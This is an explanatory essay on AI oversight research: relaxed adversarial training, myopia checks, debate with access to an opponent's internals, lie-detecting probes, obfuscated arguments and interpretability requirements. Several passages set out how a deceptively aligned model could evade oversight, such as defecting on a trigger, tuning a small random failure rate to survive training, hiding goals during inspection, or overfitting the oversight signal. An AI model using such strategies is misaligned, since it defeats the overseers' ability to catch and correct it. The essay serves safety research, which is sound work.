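Hubinger considered leaving the adversary out for this reason but saw two advantages in keeping it. Developers can limit pseudo-inputs to a form that makes P_M's task easier. They can also train the adversary for its own task by rewarding it for pseudo-inputs on which P_M predicts that M will fail. If the adversary is a separate system, the developers have to make sure that it is acceptable too. Hubinger suggested one that only proves theorems and has too little information about the world to learn complex deception. It would prove statements of the form "if α is true, there is an input on which M behaves unacceptably" and receive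 more reward when P_M assigned α a higher probability.

The process might also never settle, because the situations M meets in deployment depend partly on how training turns out. One reader worried that training M on a proposed situation could make that situation less likely to arise, so the adversary would stop proposing it. Without further training on it, the situation could become likely again. The reader suggested having P_M estimate what would happen if training stopped immediately and the developers deployed M as it was.

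### Five kinds of model that are hard to catch

Hubinger considered five cases that any method of this kind would have to handle. The simplest is a model that has a small, random chance of failing at every step. Its failures have no trigger for an adversary to describe, so the developers have to rely on the model's record. How much a clean record shows depends on how long the model will be in use.

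Let p be the probability that M behaves acceptably at any one step. Assume that the steps are independent and identically distributed, which means that p is the same at every step, in training and in deployment, and that one step does not affect another. Assume also that before training every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After n steps without a failure, high values of p have become more likely, and the probability density is (n + 1)pⁿ. The chance of getting through m more steps is pᵐ. Averaging this over all values of p gives

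∫₀¹ (n + 1)pⁿ · pᵐ dp = (n + 1) / (m + n + 1)

The chance of at least one failure in deployment is whatever remains:

1 − (n + 1) / (m + n + 1) = m / (m + n + 1)

After a million clean training steps, the chance of a failure is about 1% over 10,000 deployment steps and about 50% over a million. A clean record is therefore reassuring only if M takes far fewer steps in deployment than in training, and widely used models may take far more. The starting assumption is deliberately pessimistic, since developers may have good reason to think random failures are rare.

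If the developers can recover from one failure and only a second would be disastrous, the risk falls roughly to its square, so 1% becomes one or two in 10,000. If disaster would take two failures in a row, the risk over the same 10,000 steps falls to a few in 100 million. Continuing to train M after release would not by itself have this effect. In this calculation, a training step differs from a deployment step only in that the developers can undo the damage, and a deployed model will sometimes take actions that nobody can undo.

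A deceptively aligned model is harder to handle because it looks for differences between training and deployment, so the steps are no longer identically distributed. Hubinger calls this conditional defection, and the model that waits for the factors of RSA-2048 is an example. A pseudo-input can describe that trigger, but only after the overseer has found it in the weights. M might compute the same rule in such a tangled way that nobody recognises it, and establishing that two circuits do the same thing generally takes a lot of computation. Latent adversarial training was a later attempt to avoid the need for a description by having the adversary alter M's activations directly.

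A deceptive model that finds no difference between training and deployment can still misbehave at random on a small share of steps, and its first failure may come after training. If it behaves well on each step with probability p, the chance of n clean training steps followed by at least one failure in m deployment steps is pⁿ(1 − pᵐ). This is highest when pᵐ = n/(m + n). The chance of a failure in deployment is then m/(m + n), almost exactly the baseline for random failures.

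With a million training steps and 10,000 deployment steps, M's best strategy is to misbehave about once in a million steps. It then has a 37% chance of getting through training without misbehaving, followed by a 1% chance of misbehaving in deployment. So if M cannot tell training from deployment, it is hardly more likely to misbehave deliberately than by accident. Deliberate misbehaviour could still do more damage, because M might choose the inputs that matter most.

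Another hard case is a model that learns or searches as it works. For example, M might train a smaller policy to handle part of its task. That policy might be deceptive even if the overseer has established that M is not. If M is deceptive, it could bias the search towards policies that share its goals.

Suboptimality alignment, in which a model behaves well only because it has not yet worked something out, is difficult for a different reason. A model that changes its behaviour when a particular event occurs must contain a test for that event, which the overseer could look for. But a model that would become deceptive only after learning a new fact may contain no such test, because it has never considered the possibility. One reader noted that the adversary has to propose the situation in advance, while the model only has to recognise it when it occurs. Other AI systems might also seek out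 such situations to exploit them.

In the last case, the model M has learned its own version of the checker and uses it to predict what the overseer would call unacceptable. M may use these predictions to stay within the rules, or to find cases where the overseer would fail to object when it should. The overseer has to find every difference between M's version and its own standard. Hubinger thought records of M's training would help by showing how M's version developed and whether it had become a way to deceive the overseer.

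### What has to be true for the method to succeed

Since M helps with all three roles, an unacceptable M could sabotage its own assessment. This is the recursion problem, and Hubinger again proposed using an earlier version that the developers trust. But even an honest helper might not be able to do the job. Hubinger set out four conditions for success, in which ε is the highest risk that the developers are willing to accept:

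- If P_M puts a model's risk below ε, the true risk is below ε.
- If a model's true risk is above ε, there is a pseudo-input that would convince P_M of this.
- The adversary can find that pseudo-input without too much difficulty.
- Training can find, without too much difficulty, an acceptable model that P_M is confident has a risk below ε.

To estimate risk accurately, P_M needs a good idea of what M will encounter in deployment. That knowledge could be dangerous if M has it too, because it would help a deceptive M recognise when training is over. P_M also has to judge situations it can't sample, such as inputs containing the factors of RSA-2048. Hubinger thought this might be manageable because a condition that M doesn't know about or can't test should not change how M behaves, so P_M can ignore it. Amp(M) should know about any condition that M does know about, since it has M's help. This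 reasoning does not cover a suboptimality-aligned model, which may respond to something it has never thought of.

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, working on Christiano's theoretical agenda, later tried to develop a general method for estimating very small risks. Suppose they can run a model only 10,000 times and it never fails. They can't tell from the runs alone whether it fails once in 100,000 times or once in a trillion. They hoped to estimate the risk more accurately by examining how the model works, breaking a rare failure into several less rare events and multiplying their probabilities.

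For example, a model might fail only when an input has three unusual properties at once, each of which appears in two of 10,000 samples. If the properties are independent, the chance of all three is 8 in a trillion. If they always occur together, it is 2 in 10,000, or 25 million times higher. How often they occur together depends on the world, not on the model, so inspecting the model may not reveal it. The researchers replied that the overseer needs to know the odds only as well as the model does. A former team member said that, after a year there, they still could not explain what this meant.

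An early method did worse than importance sampling, a standard technique that samples suspicious inputs more often and then corrects for the oversampling. The experiments tested only the estimation of small probabilities, not an amplified overseer or training with the penalty. They suggest that P_M will be hard to build, but do not show that it is impossible.

The researchers also planned to use their estimates as a training signal, with an adversary looking for input distributions on which the estimated risk was high. The RSA-2048 example is a problem for this plan because an adversary that does not know the factors can only build a distribution containing an enormous number of guesses. The right answer is such a tiny fraction of them that the training signal disappears. Hubinger's pseudo-input can refer to the factors without listing any guesses, but P_M then has to reason about an input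 it cannot construct.

Catching unacceptable models may be easier than it sounds, because uncertainty in P_M is enough to reject a model, without proof that it is unacceptable. Suppose the developers accept a risk of at most 0.1%, and P_M initially assigns a 5% risk to any model whose workings are not understood. A deceptive model that hides its workings stays at 5% and fails. To pass, it would have to make P_M rate it as transparent and safe when it is neither. The adversary only has to point to a plausible failure that the visible parts of the model do not rule out.

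The same caution makes the condition about acceptable models the hardest to meet. An acceptable model that P_M does not understand stays at 5%, so it fails too. To get below 0.1%, a model has to be acceptable and so easy to understand that the overseer can rule out almost every way it might fail. Training has to be able to find such a model, and the model has to be nearly as capable as the ones developers would otherwise have built. Hubinger thought the rest of the method should mostly work if such models exist and had little chance if they do not.

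Hubinger suggested combining three ways of getting a more transparent model: improving the tools used on a finished network, rewarding M during training for being easy to inspect, and building the network so that its parts have separate functions. In one design, separate parts would hold M's knowledge of the world, its method of searching for plans and its objective. The overseer would use transparency tools to confirm that nothing had leaked between parts and then examine the objective directly. One reader objected that many ways of being intelligent probably do not divide up so neatly.

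Hubinger thought transparency might still be useful if the overseer could read only M's knowledge of the world, because it would show what M believes about the differences between training and deployment. The developers could then use M only in situations it could not distinguish from training, where the calculation for independent steps would apply.

They could also train several models and act only when all of them agree. A single acceptable model would then be enough to block an unacceptable action. If each of three models independently has a 10% chance of being unacceptable, the chance that all three are is 0.1%. But models trained in similar ways are likely to share faults, and if they always do, the chance is still 10%.

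### Checking for myopia

Hubinger came to prefer a version of the method without pseudo-inputs. The overseer checks whether M has a property that rules out deception, instead of asking in which situations M would misbehave. Hubinger calls this property an acceptability predicate, and the penalty depends on how confident the overseer is that M has it.

Hubinger gave several reasons for not looking for deception itself. A model may become deceptive later even if it is not deceptive now. One that is already deceptive will try to hide it, and may get better at hiding it as it becomes more capable. Training may also make this worse. If the overseer detects and penalises a clumsy attempt at deception, the smallest change that removes the penalty may be to make the deception less clumsy, which would look from the outside as if training had solved the problem.

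Hubinger also cited Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can decide for every possible program whether it behaves deceptively. This argument is weaker because an overseer only has to judge the networks that training produces.

The alternative is to find a property that a model must lose before it can become deceptive. The overseer can then notice the loss while M still has no reason to hide anything. Myopia, Hubinger's main candidate, fits because a deceptively aligned model can't be myopic, since it has to behave well now for the sake of something it can do later. If the robot on the grid had cared only about the current episode, it would have headed for its own corner immediately, and the developers would have seen that its objective was wrong.

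A myopic model can still give far-sighted advice. In one version of myopia, M returns the answer it predicts HCH would give, where HCH is an imagined tree of people who consult copies of themselves. Those people can think about the distant future, so M's answer may take it into account. M's own objective is only to match their answer, and does not depend on what happens afterward.

Around 2020, Hubinger set out requirements for any such property. One is that every model with the property must be safe from deception. Another is that when a model is not deceptive, the overseer must approve it only if it has the property. Hubinger deliberately required nothing of the overseer when the model is deceptive, because such a model might be able to fool any check.

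The method therefore depends on training never reaching a deceptive model. This requires a buffer of models that have lost the property but are not yet deceptive, wide enough that training cannot jump across it between inspections. Within the buffer, the penalty must always push M back towards the property. The buffer could be wide early in training and disappear later, once M is capable enough to hide its deception as soon as it starts. An overseer that had caught every earlier problem would get no warning.

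The remaining requirements are that the best model with the property must perform nearly as well as the best safe model without it, and that checking for the property must not slow training too much. A stricter property gives a wider buffer but rules out more safe and useful models. If it were strict enough to specify exactly how M should work, there would be no point in using machine learning, since developers train networks to do things they do not know how to specify.

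One reader objected that M might learn to look acceptable to the overseer without being acceptable. Hubinger agreed that this was one of the main concerns, but thought it could be solved as long as M was not yet trying to deceive anyone. The problem would then be ordinary overfitting, where a model learns to fit its particular training signal but misses what the signal stands for. He hoped myopia would be easy enough to verify to keep this problem under control. But he did not demonstrate a way to verify it, and he later stopped work on the agenda and changed some of his views.

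The argument also assumes that the model is not deceptive when training begins. Hubinger thought this fairly likely for a network with random weights, because deception requires some understanding of the training process. It is less certain when developers start with a language model already trained on a large amount of text and then try to make it safe.

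## How would debaters use access to each other's internals?

An amplified overseer relies on help from a model that may have an incentive to hide its own faults. Debate instead has an opponent inspect the model and rewards the opponent for finding faults. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed letting each debater see the activations that the other had produced earlier in the debate. They expected this to make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". In the scheme Hubinger analysed in 2020, a debater can win by showing the judge what it finds in its opponent's internals.

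### From arguing to inspecting

The scheme starts with ordinary debate between two copies of the same model, called Alice and Bob. Alice answers first and can take any position, so training should lead Alice to the answer it has the best chance of defending. After training, users need only ask for Alice's opening answer. That answer is trustworthy only if honest positions are the easiest to defend, which Hubinger considered a very open question. A complicated position may be harder to defend than a simple one, even if it is true.

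In cross-examination, a debater questions an earlier copy of its opponent. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues developed this at OpenAI in 2019 while running debates between people, as they explain in *Writeup*. They settled on short physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, within ten minutes. Free-form debates had been unreliable even when very capable judges spent about an hour on them, partly because the dishonest debater could keep changing the meaning of their words.

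Counting prime numbers illustrates the problem. There are eight primes up to 20, but the dishonest debater claims there are nine. As part of its case, it claims there are five up to 10, counting three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, there are two, but the debater has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, there is only one. The debater can use whichever meaning supports the step being challenged.

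To prevent this, the opponent puts the question to a copy of the debater saved when it made the claim. The copy has no information about which step the opponent will attack, so it can't choose the meaning that best defends that step. If it answers consistently, the opponent attacks the step that is false under that meaning. Otherwise, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction. In theory, cross-examination extends the problems that perfect debaters can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long.

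Each debater gets transparency tools for inspecting a saved copy of the other from any earlier point in the debate. A debater can win by presenting evidence that the other's thinking is deceptive or otherwise dangerous.

In a hypothetical debate, a company asks whether a software update is safe to install. Alice says yes. Bob objects that the update sends data to an outside server, and Alice replies that it sends only routine reports. Bob asks the copy of Alice saved after that reply whether routine reports include customer records, and the copy says no. Bob believes otherwise but cannot find the line responsible among two million lines of code, so Bob examines the saved copy with a probe trained to detect statements that a model believes to be false. The probe gives the reply about routine reports a score of 0.96 and Alice's other statements less than 0.1. Alice answers that the probe reacts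 to any mention of customer data, since it also gave 0.9 to a true statement about the company's privacy policy. The judge must decide whether the high score is evidence of a lie or the result of a faulty probe.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

Bob's trouble with the two million lines is a version of the obfuscated argument problem, which turned up in the physics debates and which Barnes and Christiano named in *Debate update* in December 2020. Both debaters know that a conclusion is wrong, but the argument for it has a few false steps among many true ones, and neither knows which are false. The honest debater can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere.

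Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration is a debate about whether RSA-2048, a number nobody had been able to factor, is a product of smaller primes. The honest debater runs a standard test which shows that it is, and offers a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims, in effect, that the smaller factor is not below X and also that it is not above X. To say which claim is false, the honest debater would have to know on which side of X the factor lies. Anyone who could do that for every X could repeatedly halve the range and find the factor in about a thousand steps. Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to defeat a real debate, because the judge could see that factoring is much harder than running the test, but the physics arguments were harder to dismiss.

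A dishonest debater can build a flawed argument without planning where the flaw will be. It repeatedly picks supporting claims that are probably true if its answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if its answer is wrong. If the answer is wrong and the claims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about 1 in 1,000. At least one is almost certainly false, and the debater can honestly say that it doesn't know which.

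A sound argument may look no better to the judge than an obfuscated one. Honest arguments in the physics debates were less than half finished after 20 to 30 steps, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a step to side with the honest debater. Even if each of 30 independent steps is 99% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is only 74%. A dishonest opponent can therefore object that there is probably a mistake somewhere, and an honest opponent would make the same objection to an obfuscated argument.

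Barnes and Christiano had no solution. They concluded that judges could trust only arguments small enough for someone to find a flaw in them, or robust enough to survive a few flaws. The NEXP result does not help, because it assumes debaters have unlimited computing power.

Inspection could give the judge evidence beyond the steps of the argument. A debater that offers an obfuscated argument knows its conclusion is wrong, while an honest debater believes its own. If a tool could read that difference from the activations, the honest debater could win without finding the flaw. Bob would only have to show that Alice knows the update leaks the data, not which line of code leaks it. The tool would have to read what the debater believes about the conclusion. Comparing the argument with the reasoning behind it would not be enough because, as Barnes and Christiano pointed out, the two may also differ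 when the debater is honest. For example, an expert may know an answer from long experience but have to build a step-by-step case for a layperson.

Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions have no justification short enough to check, so overseers would need a way to trust what a model has learned from data. A debater might use transparency tools to show the judge which learned pattern its answer relies on and how often that pattern has been right in cases with known answers. The tools would help less when the model is sincerely mistaken, because both debaters would believe the same wrong answer.

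### Two obstacles to training the debaters

The developers need a rule for what counts as misconduct, and "no deception" will not work. In Hubinger's version, Bob has to defend the second most probable answer, so it makes arguments it does not believe. An accurate probe for statements the model disbelieves would flag Bob in almost every debate, and penalizing it for this would discourage it from doing its assigned job. Since Alice and Bob are copies of one model, training would push the same weights both towards and away from arguing for answers the model disbelieves.

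Irving and colleagues described a version of debate without this conflict. Their debaters choose what to argue for and may give the same answer, so nobody has to lie. The debaters still compete, because either can win by giving a better answer or finding a flaw in the other's case. But for experiments with people, Irving and colleagues recommended assigning sides at random, because if both debaters chose to be honest, the experiment would not show whether a lie could succeed.

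Hubinger tentatively suggested requiring myopia over a whole debate instead. A debater could then say whatever might win the current debate, as long as it did not care about what happened afterwards. This would allow Bob's advocacy but rule out deceptive alignment, though Hubinger thought the condition might be hard to enforce. It would also change what the debaters look for, because Alice's false statement about the update would no longer be misconduct in itself. The judge could still use the probe's score to decide which answer to believe.

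The debaters also have to learn how to inspect a model, that doing so can win a debate, and what bad behaviour to look for. In self-play, they can learn only from what happens in their own debates. If neither debater is ever deceptive, they get no examples of a correct accusation of deception. Developers could supply deceptive debaters for them to learn from, but that would mean creating deceptive models, which they wanted to avoid.

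Debates with assigned sides supply many statements that the speaker disbelieves, and debaters could practise on those. But a model that argues for a wrong answer because the rules require it may have very different internals from one that is hiding a goal of its own. Models that researchers built to hide something might be better practice, provided they resemble models that become deceptive by accident.

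### How a judge could check a claim about activations

Irving and colleagues require that debaters be unable to fake any evidence they reveal to a judge. Two debaters cannot usefully argue over whether a coin came up heads if nobody ever shows the coin. The researchers also built a game in which the judge must decide whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog. Each debater may reveal one pixel and cannot lie about its colour. One pixel is often enough, because if one debater misdescribes any part of the picture, the other can reveal the truth and win.

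The judge could verify part of a claim about activations in the same way. The computer that runs the debate can record Alice's activations and apply the probe itself, so the judge can be sure that the score was 0.96. But the score is harder to interpret than the color of a pixel, because a high score is evidence of a lie only if the probe is reliable on statements like this one.

The debaters could test how strongly a high probe score indicates a lie. Bob might ask the computer to run the probe on 1,000 statements about customer data, 500 that the speaker believed and 500 that the speaker disbelieved. If 450 of the disbelieved statements but only five of the believed ones score above 0.9, a score that high is 90 times as likely for a lie as for a sincere statement. A judge who had put the chance that Alice was lying at 10% should raise it to about 91% after seeing her reply score above 0.9.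 This only works if somebody already knows which of the 1,000 statements the speaker believed, and if the probe works as well on Alice's reply as on those statements. The second condition would fail if a debater had learned to disguise its beliefs.

A debater can also mislead the judge with readings that are all genuine. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that the framing of truthful evidence can affect how people interpret it, so a judge may verify the right proposition and still adopt the interpretation the debater chose. Activations give a debater many readings to choose from. If Bob searches 100,000 features of Alice's activations, and one in 10,000 looks incriminating by chance, he will have about ten to show the judge.

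The rules for cross-examination also allow selection, since a debater may ask the same question around ten times and show the judge only one answer. That seems fair for catching contradictions, because an honest debater should give much the same answer each time. It is less fair for activations, because even an honest model may have a few that look strange. The rules could require debaters to name the readings they want before seeing them, or to show how often the same readings occur in ordinary statements.

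### How well debate works without internals

Existing debate experiments test argument alone, and nobody appears to have tried giving debaters access to each other's internals. A search of research preprints found no experiment that gave debaters or judges evidence from a model's internals, though the search did not cover blogs and forums, where some alignment research appears first. *Latent Debate* (2025) interprets the processing inside a single model as an implicit debate and does not have separate models inspect each other.

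*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) measured whether a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger one's answers. The stronger model proposed and argued for solutions to 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. In debate, a critic then agreed or disagreed with the solution. In consultancy, the comparison condition, the judge heard only from the proposer. Neither the proposer nor the critic had to defend a view it rejected. The researchers scored judges on a 100-point scale that weights accuracy on right and wrong solutions equally.

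| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in the judge's score with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points, or +7.3 with a simpler prompt |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points, not significant |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points, not significant |

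Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairings with no gain, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judges tended to summarise the critic's view instead of testing it. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict, it had checked the solution for itself in 67–82% of cases after hearing only the proposer, but in only 16–31% with a critic present. Later rebuttals made almost no difference in any pairing. Because there were only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation of when debate helps as a well-supported hypothesis.

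If they are right, access to internals would help with only half the problem. It could make the critic better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, but it would not make the judge check the critic's claims. When a critic says that an input will break a program, the judge can run the program on that input. A claim about activations is harder to test, so a weak judge may be even more inclined to trust the critic.

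These tests of judging involved no training. Training adds the risk of reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics, using verdicts from the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. When the judge saw only the solution, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy eventually fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

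Without a word limit, the critic wrote longer messages and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but sometimes kept the critic from explaining its arguments properly. The limit would probably be a bigger problem for a critic that also had to explain what a set of activations meant. Kenton and colleagues let both players reason before they spoke and hid that reasoning from the opponent and the judge, which is the reverse of what Irving and colleagues proposed. The result therefore shows that debate can reduce reward hacking without access to the opponent's reasoning.

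Human judges have so far gained more from debate than some AI judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated 100 questions about little-known developments in science and technology, with one defending a true statement and the other a false one over three turns each. About half of the 507 human participants, who were spread across five conditions, began with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Among people who judged a debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy condition, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%). Combining the verdicts of several people, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

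The AI judges knew more at the start but did not reliably improve. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which was not statistically significant. The much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The human and AI results are hard to compare directly because people started below chance and had more room to improve. An accuracy of 57.6% is still a weak signal for training and far below the 90% that Barnes and colleagues wanted on their physics questions. In some conditions, Carro and colleagues altered activations inside the open-source judges to plant prior beliefs, but they gave the judges no information about the debaters' internals.

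### Internals as a separate argument

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Theirs, written at the UK AI Security Institute, concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. The developer has to defend four claims:

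- Training has made the agent good at the debate game.
- An agent that plays the game well gives correct answers except in a small fraction of cases.
- The error rate stays low in use, because the developer keeps training the agent through debate.
- The remaining errors cannot add up to a disaster.

The last claim depends on how the developer uses the agent. In the sketch, the agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, delivers a research paper and is then reset. Suppose the agent performs 1,000 actions per run with an error rate of at most 1%, and effective sabotage requires 50 bad actions. The developer would expect at most ten errors per run, too few for effective sabotage even if the agent made each one as harmful as possible. The argument fails if a single action could cause a disaster, or if separate runs could coordinate.

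For the second claim, the sketch relies on a newer form of debate designed to handle obfuscated arguments. One model breaks its argument into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true, so the second model no longer loses just because it cannot find the flaw. The method works only for questions whose answers do not change when those estimates are slightly off. Buhl and colleagues did not know how to show that the questions that matter meet this condition, and did not think anyone could yet make a strong safety case from their sketch.

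Their debate game does not use evidence from internals. They suggest combining that evidence with the case for debate as a separate argument, so that the two together might be convincing even if each has flaws. Hubinger's scheme makes the two arguments less independent, because a debater that loses whenever a tool exposes it has an incentive to become harder to read. If the developers keep a tool out of the game, they can use it to check the trained model without having rewarded the model for defeating it.

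They also suggest that interpretability could help with the first claim, by showing whether training has stalled because the debaters avoid certain moves. This matters for any scheme in which copies of a model inspect each other. If two copies, Alice and Bob, share a hidden goal, Bob could win a debate by exposing it in Alice, but training would then reinforce such accusations. A model that understood this might never make the accusation, and if neither copy makes it, training cannot reinforce it.

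## How good did the interpretability tools have to be?

All of these schemes depend on transparency tools that did not exist when the schemes were proposed. Hubinger explained what the tools should achieve in each scheme but not how they would work, and he often concluded that success would depend on how good they were. The schemes still imply a good deal about the tools, because each uses them at a different point in training and for a different purpose.

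### Five demands

The most basic requirement is coverage, meaning that the tool reveals any serious fault in a model. Explaining some parts of a network very well is not enough, because an overseer who finds nothing wrong needs to know whether the model is sound or the tool has missed a fault.

A tool may work well on ordinary models and still fail on a deceptive one. A model that learned the wrong goal by accident has no reason to hide it, but a deceptive model might keep the goal out of its reasoning whenever it expects an inspection.

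Training a model on a tool's output can make the tool unreliable even if the model isn't trying to deceive anyone. If developers penalise M whenever a probe flags deception, gradient descent favours any change that stops the flags, and it may be easier to change how deception appears in the activations than to remove it. Hubinger called this overfitting the oversight signal. The danger is smaller when a tool only checks the model. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* contrasts such a tool with a helper that supplies the training signal, which a model is more likely to exploit. Developers might accept the danger in order to give feedback on how a model reached an answer, and not just on the answer. Olah argued that good tools would make this possible, as Hubinger reported in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019).

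The cost of each inspection matters more when the overseer has to inspect M more often. Suppose training takes a million steps and one inspection costs as much as 1,000 steps. A single inspection at the end adds 0.1% to the cost of training, and a hundred inspections add 10%. Inspecting M at every step would cost 1,000 times as much as the training. Developers could train a second model to predict the overseer's verdicts, as Hubinger suggested for the human judge in debate, but those predictions would have to stay accurate while M trained against them.

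One reader of Christiano's 2018 argument expected that ruling out every rare failure would take far more checks than training takes steps, and that the gap would widen in more complex environments. Christiano replied that checking might add little if the property being checked was easy to have and the task was hard to learn. For example, if a network with random weights already has the property, training only has to preserve it.

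The tools also have to remain practical as models grow. A method that takes a team a year to apply to a small network is of little use on one a thousand times larger, unless researchers can automate most of the work.

The table compares what four of the schemes require of a tool. "Stated" marks a requirement that Hubinger gave in his overview or in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, and "inferred" marks one that follows from how the scheme works.

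| Demand | Unaided human inspection before deployment | Intermittent oversight | Relaxed adversarial training | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Stated: show any catastrophic fault in the finished model | Stated: show deception as soon as it begins, or the loss of myopia before it | Stated: give grounds to doubt every model whose risk is too high | Inferred: let a debater find a serious fault whenever the opponent has one |
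| Reliability when the model tries to mislead | Stated: needed to catch deception, and probably very difficult | Stated: needed if deception can develop between inspections | Stated: M must have no way to trick the overseer, unless training prevents deception altogether | Inferred: needed, because a debater loses if the other exposes it |
| Reliability when the model trains on the verdict | Inferred: needed only if developers retrain until a model passes | Inferred: needed to some degree, because developers retrain after a failure | Stated: needed throughout training | Inferred: needed throughout training, because the tool's findings can decide who gets the reward |
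| Cost per inspection | Inferred: can be high | Inferred: moderate, because inspections recur whenever the target changes | Stated: the scheme may need much more oversight in total, so each inspection must be cheap | Inferred: low enough for use in every training debate |
| Scaling to larger models | Inferred: a person must be able to understand the largest model without its help | Inferred: the tools must improve as M does | Stated: the tools must work on large models, or the scheme cannot compete | Inferred: the evidence must stay simple enough for a human judge |

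Hubinger stated all five demands for only one of the four, relaxed adversarial training. Debate appears to need almost as much, but he wrote mainly about whether the debaters would learn to use the tools at all.

### Knowing more about the model than the model does

In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), Christiano tried to define how well informed an overseer would have to be. He called a question-answering system "ascription universal" if it is better informed than any simpler computation it might have to judge. He presented the definition as preliminary.

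Checking that the overseer is better informed than the model requires some way to say what each believes. Christiano would simply ask the overseer. A model may not answer honestly, or may not use language at all, so he allowed every reasonable way of attributing beliefs to it. Someone might assume that a chess program is trying to win and infer from its moves that it considers a position lost. Or they might ask which facts would have changed a program's output. If a program outputs 1 for a prime number and would have output 0 had the number not been prime, in this sense it knows that the number is prime. The overseer must be better informed than the model whichever method someone uses.

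Being better informed cannot mean being closer to the truth on every question, because an ignorant guess is sometimes right. Christiano therefore defined it by what an outside observer, such as a developer, would trust:

E[X | Φ] = E[E₁[X] | Φ]

Here X is any quantity that stays within fixed limits, E is the observer's expectation, E₁ is the overseer's, and Φ is any suitably simple information about what the overseer and the model believe. The equation means that the observer still adopts the overseer's estimate of X after learning any such information. Suppose the overseer puts the chance that a software update leaks customer data at 2%, but M's activations suggest that M's estimate is 90%. If the observer would give any weight to M's estimate, the overseer fails the test, because M seems to have information that the overseer missed.

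An overseer that met the definition would solve the informed oversight problem. If a model reworded an existing novel and had information about which one it used, the overseer would have that information too and could penalise the model. But the definition also requires things unrelated to safety. One reader pointed out that the overseer would have to know every fact the observer knows, even a random number the observer had just thought of. Christiano hoped a better definition would not depend on the observer in this way.

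In Christiano's ideal version of the problem, the overseer might be a debate between perfect debaters, who could find the best argument on any question without looking inside the model, M. In his practical version, the debaters are ordinary models, and the overseer may use M's weights and activations from the whole of its training as hints. Interpretability has to help make up for the debaters' limitations. Christiano thought that none of the practical versions he listed would meet the standard without further ideas. He was especially worried about models whose methods "just work", with no argument that a person could follow.

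In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger narrowed the standard to questions that matter for oversight. Most of these concern M's internal structure, so he concluded that Amp(M) must know more about M than M does. This is plausible because people know little about how their own brains work, and M may likewise have no special insight into its weights. But even this would not expose suboptimality alignment, since M does not know what it would do in a situation it has never considered.

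In *Nuances with ascription universality* (2019), Hubinger described another gap. If someone recorded a deceptive model's answer to every possible question in a lookup table, the table would do the same harm as the model but contain no hidden reasoning for an overseer to find. Real models are not lookup tables, but when developers train one model to copy another, as they do in amplification, the copy could similarly pick up harmful answers without the reasoning that first produced them. The overseer would then have to understand the training process as well as the finished model.

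### Inspection, training and architecture

Hubinger's three ways of making a model more transparent were better tools for a finished network, rewards for being easy to inspect, and a design that keeps functions separate. He called them inspection, training and architectural transparency. He also listed what an overseer would most need to learn about M:

- what M knows about the world, including knowledge that does not show in its answers
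- which factors affect its decisions most, especially any condition on which its good behaviour depends
- what it would do in situations that nobody can reproduce, such as seeing the factors of RSA-2048
- what its objective is, if it searches for plans

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* sketches two ways the methods might work together. One is the design that separates M's knowledge of the world, its search for plans and its objective. It rests on the conjecture that the most capable models will be coherent optimisers, which divide naturally into these parts. The overseer has to check that the objective is the right one, but the other two parts only have to be value-neutral, meaning they would serve any set of values equally well. Hubinger suggested testing for value-neutrality with impact measures, which estimate how far an action favours some values over others.

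The other sketch does not rely on the conjecture and gives M no objective. M only predicts, and a person uses what M has learned to make decisions, as in microscope AI. Hubinger thought a model's knowledge might be one of the easiest things to locate, because it should lie in the parts of the network that carry the most information about the outside world. But here too, prediction may be inseparable from search, and Hubinger noted that developers would have to exclude questions such as "what is the best action for this agent?" or find a safe way for the model to answer them.

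Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who wrote for the Alignment Newsletter, was the reader who objected that intelligence may not divide so neatly. He was fine with studying a system that does divide this way to gain insight, but he worried about proposing it as a plan. The reply was that the idea took up only a small part of the essay. Shah then dropped his comment from the newsletter because he could not explain clearly what bothered him.

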